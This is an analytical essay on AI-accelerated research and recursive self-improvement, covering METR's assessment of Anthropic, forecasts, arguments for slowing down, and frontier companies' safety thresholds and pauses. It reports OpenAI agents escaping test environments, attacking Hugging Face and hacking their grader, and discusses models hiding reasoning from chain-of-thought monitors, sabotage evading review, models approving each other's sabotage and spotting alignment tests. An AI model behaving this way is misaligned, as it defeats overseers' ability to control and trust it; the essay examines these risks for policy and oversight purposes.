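Cotra's "naive extrapolation" puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with each better model speeding up work on the next. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's internal data on how much research is done by AI. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

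These extrapolations hold only if the uplift keeps rising fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, there is enough research compute to test the extra ideas, and progress on well-specified tasks carries over to work such as choosing research directions. Any of these conditions could fail even if METR's estimate of the current pace is correct.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is significant evidence because METR saw internal data on Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Anthropic's compute is also still growing rapidly, so the finding does not show that progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

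Davidson assesses the fixed-compute case by dividing the loop into three stages:

1. **More capable models supply more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour.
2. **More labour raises total research effort.** The recent speed-up counts against the view that compute was already a tight bottleneck, but compute could still become one later. Some algorithms may also be discoverable or useful only as training runs get larger.
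3. **More research effort produces more capable models.** Davidson thinks this effect is slightly stronger than expected, because reinforcement learning made progress easier.

The evidence for the second stage depends on whether research compute stayed on trend, which is disputed. If it did, and algorithmic progress still became 2.5 times as fast, labour must be able to replace compute to a considerable degree. That would rule out, for instance, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with equal weights, which allows research to go at most twice as fast. But if Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, the absence of a bottleneck is much less surprising.

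The third stage has a similar complication. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that progress is faster but doubts that AI caused it should conclude that research effort turns into capability more easily than expected. That would make a future feedback loop stronger, even though AI has contributed less so far. But if the extra progress came from a single method, such as reinforcement learning, another method with similar gains may not come soon.

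On a rough calculation, even a large uplift might not be enough for the loop to sustain itself. If AI's uplift grew from nothing to tenfold while Anthropic gained 29 points on AECI, each point raised research labour by about 8%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 15%. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, an 8% rise in labour increases research effort by only about 4.5%. The loop would then need a return to research of more than 3, well above the range of 0.8 to 2.1 implied by the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list.

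On these assumptions, progress could be much faster than before and still not keep accelerating on fixed compute. The calculation treats a point on AECI as equal to one on Epoch AI's public index, and it averages over a year. The latest points may have raised labour by much more than the average, especially if AI is starting to take over tasks that used to hold up everything else, so the calculation should not be treated as a ceiling.

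### How far forecasters disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because people are forecasting different events. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. By this he means that a person could tell the model to make a better version of itself, and it would do so without help. He bases the forecast on a trend that he expects, if anything, to speed up. Axios notes that such statements also help Anthropic position itself as the responsible AI company.

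Forecasters were more cautious before the recent evidence appeared. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is now about a twofold speed-up, and its team would not have been surprised by threefold. That estimate covers one company and only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong, but progress since the survey has moved in the direction they thought less likely.

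Early automation also does not imply an explosion. METR's report moved Davidson strongly toward expecting AI research to be automated soon, but only moderately toward expecting progress to then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson thinks this acceleration "could go either way". Even without it, Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast.

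### Telling a faster rate from a rising one

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that keeps accelerating after a company stops hiring and freezes its training and research compute. AI companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily. A more realistic test is whether progress keeps accelerating while staff and compute grow at a constant pace. That would be good evidence that the loop is strengthening, but it wouldn't prove that the loop could continue without the extra chips and people.

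A rising rate takes time to detect. The table compares three possible futures, each starting from Anthropic's current pace of about 29 AECI points a year.

| Future pace | Points gained in 6 months | Points gained in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back at once to 15 points a year | 7.5 | 15 |
| Stays at 29 points a year | 14.5 | 29 |
| Rises steadily, doubling every year | 17 | 42 |

A return to the old rate should be visible fairly soon. But after six months, a rising rate would put scores less than three points above where a constant rate would, a difference of about five weeks of progress at the current pace. A single model that reached staff a month early could produce most of that difference. In METR's graph, dprkay noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what appear to be early and later versions of the same models. After a year, the difference would be 13 points, which is much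 harder to explain by timing.

The capability scores should also be compared with uplift. If ideas keep getting harder to find, Cotra's argument implies that uplift has to rise just to keep the rate of progress constant. If uplift levels off while progress stays as fast, something else must be contributing, such as more research compute or a new method. If uplift keeps rising but progress slows, a bottleneck or diminishing returns are outweighing the extra uplift. Companies could track uplift by repeating randomised comparisons like METR's pilot with each new model, on several kinds of research task.

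The order of events would also help identify the cause. If AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should pick up after staff get a much better model, with a delay while they use it to develop the next one. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the pace should instead pick up as companies expand that kind of training, and level off once the method stops improving. The two causes are hard to separate when a company expands this training and gives staff a better model in the same month, so a record covering several models would be much more useful than one jump.

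All of these tests need figures for research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate compute and how much of their AI research AI performs, and gives a first snapshot from inside the company. One snapshot can't show whether research compute has grown faster than before, but a regular series, especially one that began before October 2025, could show which row of Tadepalli's table is closest to the truth.

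A company could get an answer sooner with a simpler form of the experiment Cunningham and colleagues suggested. It could give a new model to all its research teams but give more compute to only a randomly chosen half. If the teams without extra compute sped up almost as much as the others, compute would not yet be an important constraint. If only the teams with extra compute sped up, Tadepalli would be right that AI's contribution depends heavily on compute. The company would have to repeat the experiment as models improved, because a bottleneck that is harmless at an uplift of 3 could stop the loop at an uplift of 30.

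## Why evidence of the loop is taken as a reason for caution

An AI company can have good reason to slow down even if no intelligence explosion is coming. Progress that has doubled in pace, partly because of AI, already leaves people less time to make each new model safe. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, distinguishes progress in safety research, evaluation of the risks, and restraint in building more capable systems. Most arguments for restraint are based on the worry that safety research and risk evaluation will fall behind.

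### Less time after a warning

The simplest argument is about time:

1. A dangerous capability often shows itself first in an incident that does little harm.
2. People need a certain amount of time to respond, for example by finding the cause, building safeguards or passing a law.
3. When capability grows faster, a seriously harmful version of the same problem arrives sooner.
4. If progress is fast enough, it arrives before the response is ready.

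In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them, but they did little damage. With this incident in mind, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

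Suppose that 15 AECI points separate a harmless swarm from a catastrophic one. Anthropic's models used to gain that much in a year, but at their recent pace they would gain it in about six months. A law that takes nine months to pass would then come too late, although it would have been in time at the earlier pace.

Bottlenecks could leave more time than this. Early in 2026, AI policy writer Dean Ball considered several possibilities in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He starts from Amodei's estimate that human-led research makes a company's methods about four times as efficient each year, and asks what a much larger automated workforce would add. The last column of the table shows what each answer would mean.

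| Effect of automated researchers | Efficiency gain per year | Time to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 3.3 years |
| Modest | 4.8 times | 2.9 years |
| Twice the yearly gain | 8 times | 2.2 years |
| Ten times the yearly gain | 40 times | 1.2 years |

Ball thinks the last row is unlikely, because human researchers have probably already found most of the practical gains. Even in that row, the time to a 100-fold gain falls by less than two-thirds, though it would fall further if the yearly gain kept rising. Ball also points out that software can't produce some kinds of data, such as the recordings needed to train robots. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the fast scenario, in which AI transforms the world less than a year after automating its own improvement. In that scenario AI learns new fields mostly from synthetic data,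 so the transformation would take longer if real data turned out to be essential.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published in September before METR's assessment of Anthropic, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the calculation is right, it is a strong objection to an explosion but a weak one to the argument about warnings, which requires only that progress be faster than the response. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

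At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this forecast. Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic but unlikely that people will lose control of the future during 2027. He wants plans that would work if the crucial events came that soon and would not fail if they came later.

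### Whether safety research speeds up too

Faster AI research would be less worrying if safety research sped up with it. One of OpenAI's reasons for automating research is that an automated AI researcher can also work on alignment. But OpenAI also says that nobody can assume safety will keep pace, and acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

The same AI system could speed up capability research and safety research by different amounts. Suppose it makes work with a clear score ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. If 80% of capability research has a clear score, that research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If only half of safety research does, it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

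These percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect such a gap. Claude agents have reduced well-defined failures in small models, where they could measure success within an hour. The harder problem is whether a model will keep to its values in situations unlike its training, including when it thinks nobody is watching. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of this, and that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A company could narrow the gap by giving safety researchers more agents and chips.

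Slowing down also has a downside for safety. Pachocki notes that much of the progress in alignment came from general progress in AI. For example, only reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes out while it works. Amodei replies that today's models already provide plenty to study. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

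Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against dangerous AI built by others. Kahn calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't quite circular, since defenders may need a model as good as an attacker's. But while that is a reason to keep up with less careful developers, it doesn't justify going at full speed when the main rivals would also slow down, and Pachocki himself hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

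### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

Models now write code, prepare training data and grade answers for their successors. If a flaw in a model affects this work and people don't notice, the next model may learn the flaw and pass it on. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare misalignment becomes more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control.

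The Hugging Face incident suggests one way this could happen. An agent that hacks its grader gets a high score for bad work. If that work is a method for training the next model, the company could adopt the method because of the false score.

Flaws don't have to accumulate, however. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks. After six generations, the rate reaches about 11% if each generation misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the last, but falls to about 0.26% if each generation cuts the rate by a fifth. The argument therefore depends on whether training and testing remove more flaws than the previous model introduces, and nobody has measured this for a loop without people in it.

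Pachocki reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic allows that future models might solve alignment problems that people have not. But both companies' main training methods have known weaknesses. Rewarding good behaviour works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents still refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits. A company can instead train a model on text that encourages good values, but heavy training on very hard goals can later teach the model to distort its reasoning to suit the goal.

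It is also getting harder to tell whether alignment has improved. Chain-of-thought monitoring works best when training never rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, because the model then has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on it less and less:

- **Mixed reasoning and communication.** Models increasingly reason while they talk to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those conversations.
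- **Control over reasoning.** Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- **Less need to write it out.** Models can do more without any written reasoning.

A fall in visible misbehaviour could then mean that a model is better aligned or that it hides more of its misbehaviour. This is the most serious form of the inheritance argument, because the people running the loop would not know whether flaws were growing or shrinking. Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable, for instance by also monitoring activity inside the network.

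### More work than people can check

People at AI companies can't read everything their agents produce, and the amount is growing. If they use work that nobody has checked, errors and sabotage can go unnoticed. Anthropic imagines a future in which 100 people could do the work of 10,000. If those 100 spent all their time checking, each would have less than five minutes to check every eight hours' worth of work. One Anthropic employee says that on bad days, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

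Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every change, but it finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose that agents make 10,000 changes in a month and ten of them are sabotage. If people examine 1% of the changes, there is about a 10% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten. If they examine 10%, the chance rises to about 65%, and the reviewers still have to recognise the sabotage when they see it.

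AI can do much of the reviewing too, as it already does at Anthropic. This helps most when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. If each of two independent reviewers misses 20% of faults, only 4% get past both, but if both miss the same faults, 20% still get through. Copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same faults, and a misaligned model might deliberately approve another's sabotage.

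If a company refuses to use unchecked work, a shortage of oversight slows the loop. Pachocki expects something like this when he writes that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress. Competition makes the shortage dangerous, because a company that skips the checks can go faster than one that waits for them.

### Work that outsiders cannot see

A company can use its strongest model for research months before the public hears of it. Laws and tests that apply only at release would come too late to affect how that model helps build the next one. Ball expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely behind closed doors, with no single recognisable event. He compares the public to a bystander watching one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is huge to anyone inside the cars, but the bystander may notice only that both are very fast.

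Pausing public releases can make this problem worse if the company keeps using its new models for research, because the loop continues while the public can't see what the most advanced models can do.

Amodei's main remedy is to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. He calls this the key step for checking any promise to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that supervision works in banking because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what their neighbours at Anthropic earn to eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

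The job offer and the redactions during METR's assessment of Anthropic support part of this criticism, although METR was open about both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, which would answer Karpf's point about enforcement but not the one about pay.

Amodei's proposals would also require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and would let testers block training as well as release, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a broader case for such measures in his newsletter Import AI (2026). He compares the think tank IFP's proposals for monitoring automated research to the pedals and sensors of a car, because they would make it easier to slow down in a crisis without committing anyone to doing so.

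### When a small lead grows

A company that is three months ahead today may have a much larger advantage once progress speeds up. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. The leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. With a large enough advantage, one company or country could gain power that nobody else could check. Pachocki lists extreme concentration of power among the outcomes to prevent.

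The leading company's advantage grows only if the loop keeps speeding up and the company keeps its methods to itself. The gap narrows when staff change jobs or rivals copy published ideas. If progress slows because ideas get harder to find, a three-month lead gives less of an advantage over time.

This argument can also make companies less cautious. If a small lead may become decisive, each company has a reason to race for it, even if all of them would be safer going slowly. Pachocki, for example, says OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because that is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

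Anthropic similarly objects that pausing alone would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is needed. That is true of a long pause, but a company with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and still be ahead. Amodei also argues that a leading company can pull others toward better practice. He asks new hires who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety policy to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often become interested in the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's method is to race toward superintelligence while racing to set a good example. This encourages rivals to do both, which does more harm than good if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate.

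### What a verifiable slowdown would require

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He uses "pacing" to mean slower progress that leaves time for safeguards. The June and November statements are compatible if he doubts that the other developers would stop.

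Anthropic says a credible pause would need several things:

- Well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each has to be able to verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement has to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips with many other purposes. Whoever secretly continues training could also take the lead. Countries have verified difficult agreements before, such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic points out that the equipment and trust needed for that took decades to build.

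Recursive self-improvement makes an agreement harder to police, because counting large training runs would not be enough. If companies froze their training compute but carried on with research, better methods would still raise effective compute. Inspectors would also need to know how much compute goes to experiments and what internal models are doing. They would have to find cheating quickly, because the faster capability doubles, the more a company gains from three months of unnoticed cheating. An agreement is therefore easier to police before the loop becomes very fast.

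In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and asks what prevents them from agreeing. Parekh reports that the other three endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours. Agreement in principle is a good start, but it doesn't provide inspectors or secure China's participation. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

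Amodei also proposes a speed limit that would not require a complete halt. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. If each generation had to contribute to the next, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait up to six, and a 90-day wait up to four.

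In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add between one and one and a half years. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first small step and an experiment. At today's pace, 14 days hardly slows anything, so whether the wait grows matters more than its current length.

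A waiting period would also be easier to check than a general promise to go slowly, since evaluators could check when staff first used a model for capability research. But a company might avoid the limit by making many small improvements, none of them large enough for the result to count as a significantly more capable model.

### Sceptics and commercial interests

Some people think the whole discussion is premature. *RSI Is the New AGI*, published in June 2026, reports that many observers think coding agents that follow engineers' requests are still far from AI that improves itself. It also notes that companies took advantage of the term's sudden popularity. The Japanese company Sakana AI, for example, launched an "RSI Lab".

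METR's later evidence makes it harder to dismiss the loop as a slogan, but there is still a gap between faster engineering and full automation. Amodei agrees that models can't yet build their successors without people. Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that Anthropic wants to give people a sense of what is coming and to reach lawmakers before they hear about the subject elsewhere. An early warning is useful if the trend continues, but it also lets the company shape how lawmakers first understand the problem.

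Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would impose on rivals the kinds of tests Anthropic already runs. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. The listing raised $81 billion in November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. The rise shows that a public commitment to caution need not hurt a company's share price, though one day's trading doesn't show why investors bought.

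Those who oppose a slowdown have commercial interests too. Parekh names Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as the main dissenter from Amodei's September proposal, and Nvidia sells chips that would be less urgent to buy during a slowdown. Investors also want new models quickly, and The Straits Times suggests this is one reason Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 60.

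## Thresholds and actions inside the companies

A company that waits until a dangerous moment to choose its precautions will have strong reasons to keep going. Several AI companies have therefore published policies that set thresholds for capability or pace of progress and list what they will do on reaching them. These policies work only if a company notices that it has reached a threshold, admits it, and then does something it would not have done anyway. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so its policy has now been tested in practice.

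### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

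1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capability to improve at twice the baseline rate.
2. The baseline is the higher of two rates: the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity.
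4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At twice that rate, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years. If training compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

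The second condition can set a higher threshold than METR's analysis did. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year with an earlier average of about 15. If the company's fastest pace over three generations, before AI helped much, was 18 points a year, the threshold would be double that, or 36, and the recent pace would fall well short.

The third condition is easier to satisfy, because AI only has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the policy required proof that AI was responsible, this disagreement might have blocked any decision for months.

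### How the definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. A model would reach it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. In March 2025 the company split the two criteria into different levels. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, it dropped the entry-level test and set the threshold at whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic clarified that wording in April.

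In July it changed the definition again to settle a case that earlier versions had left open. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that Anthropic's models would gain only 7 points a year without AI, but with AI they still gain 15. AI has more than doubled the rate of progress, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because AI could go on offsetting the scarcity of ideas indefinitely. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

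The change makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway loop, but some dangers of automated research do not depend on acceleration. In the 7-to-15 example, AI would do much of the work on its successors, so people could still miss sabotage or pass a flaw from one model to the next. The timing was also awkward, since Anthropic narrowed the definition one week before July 15, the date its next risk report covered.

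### What the policy requires

The consequences of meeting the threshold changed more than its definition did. Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised to adopt the safeguards needed to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other companies did. It now separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

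At the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and has AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the values it wants Claude to have;
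- test its models systematically for misalignment, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its progress in risk reports that at least one independent outsider reviews.

These measures could make automated research safer, but none of them limits its speed. Some will be hard to carry out well. Misalignment tests, for example, are less informative if a model can recognise them. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the test environment looks fake.

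The industry recommendations are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by themselves, while allowing for AI systems having tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

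Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

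Neither promise is likely to apply soon. OpenAI's best public model roughly ties with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic would have trouble showing a clear lead. The second promise does not bind Anthropic if even one competitor has weak precautions. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it decides when those circumstances have arisen.

### From "not yet" to "met"

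The policy requires a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

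METR was right about this. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 times that pace is less than half a point a year. Two versions of the same Anthropic model can differ by more than that. A threshold has to be an exact number, but nobody can measure a company's progress that exactly. Readers of the public report also could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

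In its review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote on November 6 that, judging by the published evidence, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

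Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during this period, which required it to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on October 26, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2. Zinner's comparison of the versions shows that the company now admitted it had missed such an acceleration in the past and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

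In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The amendment also removed a sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the news first appeared in a document written for investors.

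In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's capabilities and risks dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not think the model has met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. It adds that the model does not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. The two documents are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the other document covers where the company's research is heading.

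One of the policy's better features is that it lets a company act on what it expects. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would always act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a trend. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that METR had to leave out of its assessment.

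### What changed in practice

The determination had few visible effects in its first weeks. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow. The company had begun part of the planned work long before, launching its ambitious security projects by April. It is also considering whether to require human approval for some research decisions.

Requiring human approval would be a bigger change than adding more logging, because it would deliberately keep a bottleneck in the loop. The delay would depend on which decisions needed approval. If people had to approve only the start of each large training run, they would make a few decisions a year and hardly delay anything. If they had to approve every experiment, they would soon face thousands of requests and might stop reading them carefully. Approval is most useful for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse,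 such as letting a new model modify the code that trains its successor.

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but this commitment is not in version 3.4 of the policy.

It is also unclear whether the determination triggers the policy's strongest duties. Anthropic must get a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets the threshold. But the company met the threshold based on its expected pace of progress, and says that its newest released model has not met it. A strict reader could conclude that Anthropic has met the threshold without having any highly capable model, so the duty to get a full review has not started. The company could settle this by stating which models, if any, it now treats as highly capable.

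Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a co-founder, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, but he also credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld.

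### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies with different thresholds. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | Threshold for AI's effect on research | Threshold for full automation | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|---|
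| Anthropic | Progress at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of AI | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Carry out the plans above, and delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | "High": as much help as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Tighten security at High; halt development at Critical until it has defined adequate safeguards |
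| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Tighten security, and make a safety case before large-scale internal use |

The same evidence could therefore lead to three different responses. A twofold acceleration is at Anthropic's threshold. It might meet Google DeepMind's first threshold, which gives no number, so the company has to decide what "substantially" means. It is well below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. At Anthropic, a fivefold speed-up would mean gaining 75 AECI points a year instead of 15.

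OpenAI's framework contains the strongest duty, to halt development, but the pace of progress alone would trigger it only after the company had observed several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. A superhuman research agent would also meet the Critical threshold and could give an earlier warning, but this requires a judgement about what counts as superhuman. Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier but requires much less of the company. A policy with both an early threshold and a firm duty to slow down would do more than either company's current policy.

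### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026 because of cyber risks, not because it had measured an acceleration. One reason was its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and another was that tests suggested a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company halted reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments.

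When OpenAI announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

Despite the improvements, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again in September, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). According to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), this broader pause covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by the company's most powerful models, and OpenAI gave no date for resuming. Four days later, the company released a new model that it rated as critical for cybersecurity, since a pause in training does not prevent the release of models already trained.

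A security incident is a much clearer trigger than an acceleration in progress, which has no obvious date or repair. An incident happens on a particular day, outsiders may notice it, and engineers can often say what they need to fix before work resumes. This may be why OpenAI acted within weeks of an incident, while Anthropic and METR spent months discussing whether a number was above or below 2. But a company that stops only after incidents will not stop a self-improvement loop that speeds up without causing one.

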